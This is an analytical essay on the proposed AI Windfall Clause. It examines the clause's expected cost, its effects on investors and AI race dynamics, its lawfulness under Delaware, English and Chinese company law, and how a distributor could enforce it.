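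The argument that signing would lower political risk draws partly on mining and oil companies, which often pay for community projects to keep local support. The report also cites Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The company was clearly willing to pay to reduce its political risk, but because the offer was refused, the example is not evidence that paying works.

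O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company with windfall profits could not expect to keep them all even without a clause. Mass unemployment and concentrated wealth would create pressure to tax or seize the profits, so the clause might only replace a payment the company would have had to make anyway, and earn it some credit for generosity. Foreign governments might also hesitate to nationalise a company that had promised their citizens a share.

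How much protection a company would need to justify signing depends on the threat it faces. Suppose it earns 2% of gross world product (GWP), or $2.56 trillion, and owes $268 billion under the 2020 schedule. If it fears an extra tax of 20% on all its profits, or $512 billion, it gains by signing only if doing so lowers the chance of that tax by more than 52 percentage points. Protection against seizure is worth more. A company with a 20% chance of losing everything would gain if signing cut that chance below about 11%.

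A signatory could still owe a new tax on top of its payments under the clause, because a private contract cannot stop a government from taxing. The argument also conflicts with the report's claim that a company this rich could lobby successfully against new taxes, since such a company would have less reason to sign. The report concedes that the winner is hard to predict, but points out that the fight would waste money on both sides, so both might gain from settling in advance.

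Signing could also attract the political attention it is meant to deflect. Politicians might take it as a sign that the company expects to become enormous, and target the company for nationalisation. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that signing should suggest the opposite, since a company that expects a windfall soon has more to lose by signing. They admit that the public may not reason this way. If people did, they would give the company less credit for its generosity.

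### What the promise costs today

The 2020 report puts the expected cost of signing at $649 million. The calculation assumes that the company in the 2060 example goes on owing $488.12 billion a year, in 2010 dollars, forever. It gives a company in 2019 a 1% chance, which the authors call optimistic, of reaching this position and a 99% chance of owing nothing.

A payment that is decades away costs less than the same payment today, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. The report uses a discount rate of 10% a year, roughly what internet software companies have to offer investors for their capital. The first payment is 41 years away, so the total in billions of dollars is

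488.12 × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) = 64.93

and 1% of that is $649 million.

The usual way to apply a 10% discount rate is to divide by 1.1 for each year, because at 10% interest a company needs to set aside 90.9 cents to have a dollar next year. Multiplying by 0.9 instead makes a tiny difference for one year, but the difference compounds over 41 years, and the corrected cost is about $1.08 billion.

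The discount rate matters more than this slip. Investors normally expect a return that makes up for inflation, but the payments are in constant 2010 dollars, so a lower rate would be more consistent. At 7%, the cost rises to about $4.7 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare their $649 million estimate with Gilead's donations in 2015, which come to $414 million in 2010 dollars. Their estimate is 1.6 times Gilead's total, and the corrected figure of $1.08 billion is 2.6 times. But Gilead gave that much in a single year, whereas the $1.08 billion covers every future payment. At a 10% discount rate, it equals paying about $108 million a year. On the 2020 assumptions, then, a large technology company could still afford to sign after the correction.

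The expected cost is much higher if a windfall is closer. The table shows that cost today for a company that might earn 2% of GWP and so owe $268 billion a year, again assuming that the payments last forever and the discount rate is 10%.

| Years until first payment | 1% chance | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $0.65 billion | $6.5 billion | $20 billion |
| 20 | $4.4 billion | $44 billion | $131 billion |
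| 10 | $11 billion | $113 billion | $340 billion |
| 5 | $18 billion | $183 billion | $548 billion |

A 10% chance of owing this money starting in five years costs about $183 billion in present value, roughly 170 times the corrected 2020 figure. The higher chance multiplies the cost by ten and the shorter wait by about 31, while the smaller annual payment cuts it by almost half. To match that cost, signing would have to bring benefits worth about $18 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

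These figures depend heavily on what happens after the first payment. If the payments grew by 5% a year with the world economy, every figure in the table would double. If the company lost its lead after ten years of payments, the $183 billion would fall to $112 billion.

Share prices give a rough check on the odds of a windfall. When Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, its revenue was running at a little over $47 billion a year, according to Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* Investors were clearly paying for future profits. But a 10% chance of earning $2.56 trillion a year, starting in five years, would alone be worth about $1.4 trillion after US federal tax. That is more than the $1.3 trillion the company was worth at the end of its first day on the stock market, so investors probably thought a windfall of this size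 and speed was less than 10% likely. At a 3% chance, the clause would cost about $55 billion, or 4% of the company's value.

Under the clause, a company that earns 2% of GWP gives away about a tenth of its profits, whether that happens in five years or in 40. But the share of the company's present value that depends on those profits can change. In 2020 that share was almost zero, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues could argue that the clause would barely affect a company's incentive to innovate. Their argument is weaker for a company whose investors are paying mainly for profits it may earn in the future.

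The promise therefore costs little only while a windfall looks unlikely, and the companies most likely to earn one have the most reason to refuse. The report's argument that directors may legally sign also depends on the low cost. In 2020 the report cited some encouraging support for the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for sharing the prosperity that AI creates, from leading researchers at Google, OpenAI and Facebook. It warned that this attitude might not last. The researchers' support also does not commit their employers to pay anything.

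### Why investors might prefer companies that have not signed

Because shareholders bear the cost of the promise, signing could also make it harder for a company to raise money. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that if the companies that care most about the public are the ones that sign, this disadvantage would make a less responsible company more likely to win the race to build advanced AI.

The size of the handicap depends on the clause's expected cost. If investors would value a company at $1.3 trillion without the clause and the clause costs $55 billion, its shares should fall by about 4%. Existing shareholders take that loss, since later buyers pay the lower price. The company then has to sell about 4% more shares to raise the same amount. If the clause costs $183 billion, it has to sell about 16% more, which is a real disadvantage in an industry that needs so much capital.

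The report's remedy is to pay the distributor in shares and sell new investors preferred shares that rank ahead of the distributor's. Priority alone would do little for these investors, because it matters most when a company has too little money to pay everyone, and a company in that position would owe nothing under the clause. People who invest in AI companies hope for a large part of any windfall, so the new shares would have to carry a claim on the profits that the clause could not reduce.

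Exempt shares would protect new investors but could leave the promise worth little. Suppose a company has 100 shares when it promises a tenth of the profits belonging to them. If it later sells 900 exempt shares, the promise covers only a tenth of its profits, and the distributor receives 1% of the total. The company could then reduce the payout further by using some of the new money to buy back the original shares. A young company that kept issuing exempt shares to investors and staff would dilute the promise a little each year, even if it didn't mean to evade the clause.

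A company could also create a special class of shares at signing that pay out only if profits reach the windfall level, and put them in a trust while they are worth little. Later investors would know exactly what they were buying, but they would still pay less for it because they would expect some of the profits to go to the distributor. This is true whatever form the payment takes, so a company that signs is at a disadvantage unless its rivals sign too.

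### How a pledge could make a race safer

The race model by Bova and colleagues, in which every competitor signs, builds on an older one from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Three quantities determine how dangerous the race is:

- **Capability** is how quickly a competing team could build powerful AI if it took no precautions.
- **Safety** is the chance, from 0 to 1, that the team avoids disaster if it wins.
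- **Enmity** is the score from 0 to 1 for how much a team minds a rival's victory, with 1 as bad as disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If enmity is 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5 to the losing team.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2. It would then win, with a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, for an expected value of 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which also gives an expected value of 0.2.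 The second team therefore has no reason to reduce its safety. If the leader chose any higher safety level, the second team would gain by undercutting it.

The clause adds the pledged share, which is the part of the prize that the winner gives away, and donation enmity, the matching score for how much the companies mind the donations. The pledge reduces enmity to

effective enmity = enmity × (1 − pledged share) ÷ (1 − pledged share × donation enmity)

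The numerator includes enmity only for the part of the prize that the winner keeps. The denominator reflects that victory is also worth a little less. The leader's safety is now its lead divided by this smaller number, so its safety rises.

The table continues the same example, with a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.3.

| Pledged share | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Value to leader | Value to second company |
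|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 43% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 68% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With a 50% pledge, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 32%, and both companies are better off even though the winner gives away half its prize. The leader does best with a pledge of about 68%, the smallest that makes the race fully safe. A larger pledge would cost the leader more money without making the race any safer.

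The 2020 schedule would have much less effect, because a company that earns 2% of GWP would give away about 10% of its profits, and in this example a 10% pledge raises safety by only three percentage points. A clause designed to be cheap enough to sign may be too small to change how companies behave in a race.

In the model, companies gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually increases the risk, because the top two are more likely to be close together. In the main example used by Bova and colleagues, the formula gives a 23% chance of disaster with two companies and 45% with five. The highest donation enmity at which companies would accept a full pledge also rises, from about 0.4 with two companies to about 0.67 with five. With five, they would therefore sign even if they disliked the donations more than a rival's victory.

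### Signing early, late or together

More information can also make the race more dangerous. A company that learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was safest when nobody knew how capable any team was, including their own.

To work out when companies should sign, Bova and colleagues compare an early clause, agreed before companies know who is ahead, with a late one, agreed after everyone's capabilities are known. Early on, all the companies have the same chance of winning and so the same reason to agree. Later, the leader decides the matter, because any clause that suits the leader also suits the others. Unless the race is already fully safe, some late clause will suit everyone if donation enmity is 0.5 or less. This condition is often easier to meet than the one for an early clause, though in very dangerous races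 an early clause can be easier to agree on.

The researchers conclude from this that an early promise is credible, since companies that learn more about the race will rarely want to leave. The payoffs in their own model do not support this for a full pledge. With a donation enmity of 0.3, winning under a full pledge is worth 0.7 to the company. Winning without a clause is worth the winner's level of safety, which is above 0.7 whenever its lead is more than 0.35. This happens in about 68% of races in their main example. In most of those races the leader would have been completely safe anyway, so the clause would cost it money without making it safer.

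The conclusion doesn't follow, because companies that would accept some late clause may not want to keep the one they have already signed. A company with a small lead might accept a smaller pledge, and Bova and colleagues suggest that renegotiation could help, but a company with a large lead would want no pledge at all. The early clause therefore works only if companies cannot leave it when they find they are winning.

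The all-must-join condition addresses a different temptation, which is to let other companies sign and still benefit from the safer race. Bova and colleagues borrow the condition from assurance contracts, in which no commitment takes effect until everyone has made one. A company that refuses to sign then gains nothing, because the clause doesn't take effect for anyone. Companies also don't have to fear losing investors to a rival that hasn't signed. But any competitor can block the agreement, and a new company could enter the race after the others have signed.

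The model leaves out much of how companies compete. In it, companies choose their level of safety only once, precautions always slow them down, only one company wins, and a disaster hurts everyone equally. If safer products won more customers, or if several companies could share the market, companies would feel less pressure to cut corners, and a clause would have less to improve.

It also assumes that the winner and the losers feel the same about the donations. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit a company's managers, concentrate power in their hands and possibly intensify the race. This is plausible if managers can influence where the money goes. Suppose the winning managers value a full donation as much as keeping the profits, while their rivals mind it as much as they would an ordinary defeat. Effective enmity then stays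 at 0.5, and the pledge doesn't make the race any safer. If the rivals mind the donation more than that, the race becomes more dangerous. An independent distributor would remove most of this problem.

A newer model, from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also finds that sharing the prize can slow a race. Two rivals decide when to release an AI system that might cause a catastrophe for both. Because each suffers equally whoever causes it, the size of the catastrophe drops out of the choice between leading and following. Each releases its system too early for fear of coming second. To remove that pressure, the loser must receive at least

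share = (1 − p)D ÷ (I + 2(1 − p)D)

where p is the chance that the release is safe, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each rival, and I is the cost of the investment. If p is 90% and D is ten times I, the loser needs a third of the prize. If D is a hundred times I, it needs 48%.

Tan presents the windfall clause as a way to provide this share, but the 2020 clause gives money to the public, not to the losing competitor. A rival government might count what its citizens received as its share, but a rival company would receive little or nothing, so it would have almost as much reason to hurry as before.

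## Whether directors may lawfully make the promise

Directors sign a windfall clause on behalf of the company, though shareholders bear its cost. Company law determines whether directors may do this, and in the United States that law varies by state. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are registered, including Alphabet, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company.

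Directors of Delaware companies owe fiduciary duties, which are duties to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves.

The directors of an ordinary company can't defend a gift just by showing that it does good. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), the founder and the chief executive of Craigslist, who together controlled it, said they had adopted a takeover defence so that they could keep running the classified-advertising site as a community service. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the defence down, holding that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for shareholders. A board that signed a windfall clause would therefore have to connect it with the company's own interests.

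### How "reasonable" giving acquired a number

H2O's casebook entry *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson* explains that lawyers disagreed until after the Second World War about whether companies could give to charity at all. State legislatures settled the question. Section 122(9) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives every corporation the power to make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes" and sets no limit on their size.

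In July 1951 the directors of A.P. Smith, a maker of valves and fire hydrants, voted to give Princeton University $1,500. Some shareholders objected, so the company asked the courts to confirm that the gift was lawful. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld it in *A. P. Smith Mfg. Co. v. Barlow* (1953). LexPlug's *A. P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow* summarises the rule as allowing directors to make a reasonable gift if they reasonably believe it will both help the public and advance the company's interests.

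Delaware's main case, Theodora Holding v. Henderson (1969), concerned a gift by a company that Girard Henderson controlled and in which his former wife held a large stake. In 1967 he had the company give stock worth $528,000 to a foundation for a camp for underprivileged boys. Quimbee's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* puts the company's income that year at $19.1 million, so the gift was about 2.8% of that. The Court of Chancery read § 122(9) as authorising any "reasonable" gift, and took the tax rules on corporate giving as a "helpful guide" to what was reasonable. At the time companies could deduct gifts of up to 5% of their taxable income. Congress raised the limit to 10% in 1981, which also raised the court's guide to what is reasonable.

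The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the same test in Justice Holland's opinion in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991). Occidental Petroleum had agreed to build and fund a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. It planned to spend about $50 million on construction and $35.6 million on an annuity for running costs, together 15% of its pre-tax earnings for 1988. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the parties disagreed about whether the gift was worth 7% or 15–17% of the company's net income. The Court of Chancery found the gift within the range of reasonableness without settling on a figure.

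That is weaker support for large gifts than it may seem, because no court held a trial on whether the museum was a lawful gift. Some of the shareholders had agreed to settle. The lower court called the settlement meager but approved it because it thought their case was weak. The Supreme Court considered only whether that approval was an abuse of discretion.

The case is more useful as a guide to procedure. Occidental gave the decision to eight outside directors, who received a 96-page legal memorandum ten days before they met. The objectors complained that four of the eight had close ties to Hammer and that the committee hired independent lawyers only later. A board considering a windfall clause could avoid both complaints.

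### The argument from expected value

The 2020 legal argument for the clause relies on the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise.

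Under the clause, a company with profits above about 1.9% of gross world product (GWP) would owe more than 10% of them, which seems to fail the test for gifts. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise as of the day it was signed. Judges try to avoid hindsight because directors who feared it would take too few risks. In 2020 the expected cost of signing was small for any one company, and in return the company might gain goodwill, easier recruitment and less political risk. Delaware courts accept intangible or uncertain benefits, so directors who thought the exchange worthwhile would not be grossly negligent, and the business judgment rule should protect them.

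The argument about hindsight is sound, but it is less clear what "reasonable" means for a payment that may never fall due. The Delaware cases compared an immediate gift with one year's income. A strict limit of 10% of taxable income would forbid any gift by a company with no taxable income, which may include OpenAI and Anthropic while they make losses. A court would presumably also consider the company's wealth, as the Court of Chancery did with Occidental.

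The payments might not look outrageous even in hindsight. Under the 2020 schedule, a company gives away less than 15% of its profits until they reach about 3.8% of GWP, or $4.9 trillion. That is a smaller share than Occidental gave, by the higher estimate, to build one museum, although a signatory would pay every year. A contract could remove much of the doubt by capping each year's payment at 10% of taxable income. If taxable income matched profits, a company earning 5% of GWP would pay $640 billion under the cap instead of $1.04 trillion.

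### Zuckerberg's options

The 2020 report compares the clause with stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, to show that a company may make a promise that later becomes very expensive. In 2005 Facebook granted options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The company had been worth $100 million earlier that year. The options let him buy shares at six cents each, according to the 2019 paper by O'Keefe and colleagues. He bought 60 million shares in 2012, when they traded at $34.03, and another 60 million in 2013, when they traded at $55.12. In total, he paid $7.2 million for shares worth more than $5.3 billion. That would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

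The comparison with options supports the point about timing, but it doesn't show that a company may take on the same kind of risk for a gift. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a study of the clause under English law that its author shelved in 2023, leaves the comparison out for this reason. Options give managers a reason to work for the shareholders by rewarding them for raising the share price, which a promise to a charity doesn't do. The Delaware Code also lists the power to grant options separately, in § 122(15), and the requirement of reasonable size in Theodora concerns gifts.

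O'Keefe and colleagues overstate the case when they call stock-option pay "incontrovertibly permissible". In January 2024 the Court of Chancery cancelled options worth up to about $56 billion that the carmaker Tesla had granted Elon Musk in 2018. It found that he had too much influence over the directors who approved them and that shareholders had voted without full information. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the options in December 2025, because cancelling them would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work. That reason would not apply to a distributor that had only waited for its money.

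### Challenges that come too late

Shareholders are most likely to object when the first large payment is due, perhaps decades after the signing. By then they would probably be too late to sue. Delaware courts apply a doctrine called laches, which bars a claim if the claimant has delayed unreasonably. For breach of fiduciary duty, the courts normally treat three years from the alleged wrong as the limit.

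A shareholder might reply that each payment is a new wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues point to Kahn v. Seaboard, in which shareholders made this argument about a 1986 contract to charter ships for ten years. They sued in 1990, alleging that the contract favoured insiders. The court held that any wrong had occurred when the company entered into the contract, and that the payments were legal obligations until someone cancelled it.

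A recent decision strengthens this defence. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company gave its founder, Ken Moelis, a veto over most company decisions. A shareholder sued nine years later, and the Court of Chancery held that many of the provisions were void and so could be challenged at any time. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in January 2026. It held that the provisions were at most voidable, which meant that they stood unless somebody challenged them in time, and that the shareholder had sued too late (HSF Kramer, 2026). The court did not decide whether the provisions were otherwise lawful, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) notes.

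A late challenger would therefore try to show that a windfall clause was void. *Michelson v. Duncan* (1979) would help, because the Delaware Supreme Court there classed gifts and waste of company assets as void acts. But under the *Moelis* test, as Vice Chancellor Laster sets it out in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (2026), an act is void only if the company could not have reached the same result by any lawful route. A company could probably write a promise to donate into its charter, so the clause would probably be voidable at most. *Moelis* concerned control of a company, though, so applying its test to a gift would be an extension.

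The time limit protects only the original decision. If the directors later extended the clause or increased the payments, shareholders could challenge that new decision. Anyone who bought shares after the signing would face a further obstacle to challenging the original decision, because a person who sues on a Delaware company's behalf must have owned shares at the time of the decision being challenged.

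Even if a shareholder sued in time and persuaded the court that the directors had breached their duties, the court would still weigh the harm that stopping the payments would do to others. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2012 case over the sale of El Paso, a pipeline company, to Kinder Morgan. The shareholders had a good chance of proving their claim, but the court refused to rewrite the deal because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the new terms. In the Revlon takeover case, by contrast, the court blocked benefits that the company had promised to a friendly bidder, which had joined in the effort to shut out a rival. A distributor with close ties to the directors would face a similar risk.

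O'Keefe and colleagues think a court would almost never take away an innocent distributor's rights. That seems too confident, because Kinder Morgan was paying for what it received, and courts have traditionally protected buyers more than recipients of gifts. Section 124 of the Delaware Code also lets a court set aside a contract that exceeds the company's powers, if every party is before the court and the result is fair. The court may compensate the other side for its losses, but not for "anticipated profits". If § 122(9) authorises only reasonable gifts and a judge found this one unreasonable, the distributor might recover what it had spent on preparations but lose the windfall. The distributor would be safer if it had given the company something of value in return.

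### Once a windfall is a serious prospect

In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues aim to have the clause in place before any company has a "serious prospect" of extremely large profits. The 2020 report concedes that signing could breach directors' duties if such profits were imminent. The leading AI companies are now somewhere between having no serious prospect of such profits and being about to earn them. On the figures given earlier, the clause would cost Anthropic about $55 billion if it had a 3% chance of a windfall starting in five years, and about $183 billion if the chance were 10%.

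Costs like these don't make signing unlawful, because the business judgment rule protects expensive decisions too. Anthropic's directors, for example, have committed far more than $183 billion to computing. But directors who signed today could not argue that the cost was too small to matter. At a 10% discount rate, they would need to expect benefits worth about $5.5 billion a year to justify a cost of $55 billion. Goodwill and easier recruitment seem unlikely to be worth that much. A lower risk of punitive taxes or seizure might be, though it is very hard to measure.

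The board would need to make its own estimate of the odds rather than copy the 2020 calculation, and its estimate would have to be consistent with what the company tells investors. If the board called a windfall wildly unlikely in its minutes while the company promoted its prospects to the market, a shareholder's lawyer could use the contradiction against it. The directors themselves would probably not have to pay damages for a careless decision, because Delaware lets a company's charter exempt them and most large companies' charters do. The greater risk is that a court would refuse to uphold the clause.

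For an ordinary company, then, the 2020 argument still works if the board can make a credible case that the benefits match the cost, but a low cost alone is no longer enough.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are in a stronger position to make the promise because both are public benefit corporations, whose charters name a public purpose alongside profit. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

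These directors may give up some shareholder value for the public purpose without having to justify a gift as good for business. They meet their duties if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and do not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A promise to share about a tenth of extreme profits with the world closely fits both companies' purposes, and would probably meet this standard even if it cost tens of billions of dollars. Bostrom's version, which takes everything above a ceiling, would be harder to defend as a balance between shareholders' interests and the public purpose.

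A public benefit corporation may adopt a windfall clause but does not have to. Members of the public cannot sue because a company has done too little for them. Only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests against the public's, and they need to hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's valuation the $2 million figure applies, so many investors could afford a large enough stake to sue. Courts have rarely had to decide how far directors may favour the public. Shareholders can also vote to turn the company back into an ordinary one, but it would still have to honour contracts it had already signed.

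### Shareholder approval and the new Delaware rules

Any company could strengthen its legal position by asking its shareholders to approve the promise first. If a majority of the shareholders with no personal interest in a decision approve it freely and with full information, a court will usually let it stand. The vote should cover the actual payment schedule, because in the Investors Bancorp case (2017) the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders' approval of a general pay plan did not protect the awards that directors later chose to make under it.

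Traditionally, only a unanimous vote can excuse waste, which is a transaction so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would agree to it. So a single dissenter could still bring that claim. Anthropic's co-founders could decide most votes on their own, but their votes would not count towards disinterested approval if they had a personal stake in the distributor.

Delaware has changed its statute twice since the Court of Chancery's ruling in Moelis. In 2024 the legislature added § 122(18), which lets a company promise current or prospective shareholders that it will take, or refrain from, particular actions. The section might help a clause that pays the distributor in shares, since the distributor would be a prospective shareholder. It does little to support a promise of cash to an outside charity, because it covers only contracts with shareholders in their role as shareholders. The section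 also does not release directors from their fiduciary duties when it gives the company the power to make such a contract.

The 2025 amendments matter more when the two sides have close ties. They protect most transactions with a controlling shareholder if either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approves them on full information. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the operating company under the 2025 restructuring. If the company named the foundation as its distributor, other shareholders could attack the clause as a gift to the controlling party, and either kind of approval would now be a strong defence. The amendments also narrowed which internal records shareholders can demand, which makes a careless decision harder to expose. Neither set of changes raised the amount a company may give away.

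### England and China

English directors have more freedom. They must act in the way they honestly believe will promote the company's success, and judges do not review the merits of their decisions. *England & Wales & Windfalls* found no limit on the size of corporate gifts and concluded that signing the clause would be a breach of duty only if no reasonable director could have thought it good for the company. The most prominent English company that might sign is Google DeepMind, but Alphabet owns all of it, so a Delaware board could in practice make the decision.

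The same study warns that if AI companies publicised their clauses and urged rivals to sign, the British regulator might treat this as unlawful coordination under competition law, which would make the agreements void. The study considers this unlikely but advises signatories not to promote the clause loudly. A Delaware company that followed this advice would lose much of the goodwill that its directors need to justify signing.

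For China, O'Keefe and colleagues, who stress that they are not experts in Chinese law, relied on Article 5 of the Company Law. It required companies to "bear social responsibilities", but nobody could enforce it. Article 20 of the revised law, in effect since July 2024, requires companies to consider fully the interests of employees, consumers and others affected by their business, and states that the state encourages them to take part in public welfare activities. That makes a large gift easier to defend, but directors still owe the company loyalty and diligence, and the article doesn't specify a maximum size for gifts.

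## Whether a court could make the company pay

Even if the directors signed the clause lawfully, the distributor may have to sue to collect the money. It would then need to show that the company made a binding promise and owes the amount claimed, even if the profits are recorded in another company's accounts.

### What makes a promise to give binding

American and English courts do not usually enforce a bare promise of a gift. An ordinary contract needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor could provide consideration by promising to publicise the company's generosity and set up charitable programmes.

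If the distributor promises nothing in return, it could rely on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court enforce a promise because somebody acted on it. American courts usually state the doctrine as it appears in § 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law that they often follow but do not have to. Under § 90, a promise is binding if the person who made it should have expected others to act on it, they did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. It also treats a pledge to a charity as binding without proof that anybody acted on it. In one of the Restatement's examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five annual instalments and dies after paying two, and the donor's estate owes the rest.

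New York and California are stricter, and require the charity to show that it or somebody else acted because of the pledge. That could matter for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in California. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor, or persuading another company to sign, would be enough.

The promise would probably bind the company, but § 90 also allows a judge to limit the remedy "as justice requires". If a distributor had spent $20 million on staff and offices because of the clause, a judge might award it $20 million and reject $268 billion as absurd. The 2020 report leaves open whether a trust that pays everyone on Earth would count as charitable, so the lenient rule for charities might not help such a trust.

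A real exchange would remove most of these doubts, and it matters even more in England, where nobody can sue on promissory estoppel alone. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, the law student John Bridge points out that an English company can bind itself to a pure gift by signing a deed, a formal document that requires no exchange. He would still have the distributor provide something in return, since almost anything of value counts as consideration in English law. Given his worry about competition law, a small payment or help with the company's other donations would be safer than publicity.

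### Moving the profits or paying them out first

The simplest way around the clause is to let another company earn the profits. The 2020 schedule already counts the profits of subsidiaries, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the parent company sign too. Keeping the money abroad, as American companies have done to postpone tax, would not help, because the contract can count profits wherever the group earns them. A transfer meant to keep assets from creditors is a fraudulent conveyance, which a court can reverse.

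This leaves companies that have the same shareholders but no common parent. A signatory could, for example, give its shareholders all the shares in its AI subsidiary. Under US accounting rules, it would normally record no profit from such a spin-off, so it would owe nothing, and its shareholders would own the windfall through a company that had never signed. To prevent this, the contract would have to require any company leaving the group to sign first.

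Courts can sometimes enforce a promise despite these arrangements. In Jones v. Lipman (1962), a man who had agreed to sell a house changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled. An English judge ordered both him and the company to complete the sale. A judge would find it harder to make a similar order against a spun-off AI company that had its own staff and customers and thousands of outside shareholders.

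A company might also pay its shareholders first and leave nothing for the distributor. American companies can pay dividends only out of surplus, which is roughly what they own beyond their debts and stated capital. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sum owed under the clause counts as a debt. English companies can pay dividends only out of profits. Dividends also do not reduce the profit figure the clause uses. But a company could pay out most of its profits during the year, before the distributor's share fell due, so the contract should require it to set that share aside before each dividend.

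It should also cover disguised dividends. Suppose a company bought assets worth $5 billion from its shareholders for $500 billion, then wrote the assets down to $5 billion. If its accountants accepted the price, the shareholders would gain $495 billion and the company's reported profit would fall by the same amount.

### Selling the AI to a company that has not signed

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that selling the AI would not be worthwhile. In their example, XYZ Corp. owns AI assets worth $X trillion, and the clause takes two-thirds of the income from them. The sale price counts as profit, so the clause takes two-thirds of that too. Shareholders would therefore lose from any sale below $X trillion, and directors who agreed to one would breach their duties.

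The argument works for a flat share, but the 2020 schedule has rising rates. The table applies that schedule to a company whose AI might earn $2.56 trillion a year, or 2% of gross world product (GWP), starting next year and continuing forever. In this example, the discount rate is 10%, and the company has no other profits and sells the AI for exactly what it is worth.

| Chance of the windfall | Value of the AI before the clause | Cost of the clause if the company keeps the AI | Payment if it sells |
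|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $25.6 trillion | $2.68 trillion | $8.72 trillion |
| 10% | $2.56 trillion | $268 billion | $268 billion |
| 3% | $768 billion | $80 billion | $6.4 billion |

Once the windfall is certain, a sale is very bad for shareholders, because it concentrates many years of profit in one year and pushes the company into the 50% bracket. The argument is then even stronger than O'Keefe and colleagues present it. But if the windfall has only a 3% chance of happening, the whole sale price falls into the two lowest brackets, and selling saves shareholders about $74 billion. They would gain even if the buyer paid nearly 10% less than the AI was worth. On these assumptions, a sale saves money whenever the price is lower than one year's windfall profit.

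Directors' duties would then favour the sale. The leading AI companies are now at about that stage. A contract could forbid the company to sell its main AI systems unless the buyer takes on the clause. But that would make the systems harder to sell, and the parties would have to decide which ones to cover years before anyone knew which would be valuable.

### Why the contract has to spell out what it forbids

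Drafters will not think of everything, so O'Keefe and colleagues also count on the duty to perform contracts in good faith, which American law implies in every contract. A recent Delaware case about an earnout makes that duty look less useful. An earnout is an extra sum that the buyer of a business promises to pay if the business later meets certain targets, and it is probably the closest thing to a windfall clause that courts deal with regularly.

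In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion. It promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones, but paid none of it. One milestone required one kind of approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which then told the company to apply for a different kind. Delaware's Court of Chancery used the implied duty of good faith to treat the two as equivalent. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, calling the duty a "narrow gap-filling tool of last resort" for events that the parties could not have anticipated (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*). The parties could have anticipated the change of approval route, so they should have provided for it in the contract.

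A distributor would struggle to meet that test. In 2020, the people who proposed the clause discussed a possible sale of the AI, so the distributor could hardly call one unforeseeable.

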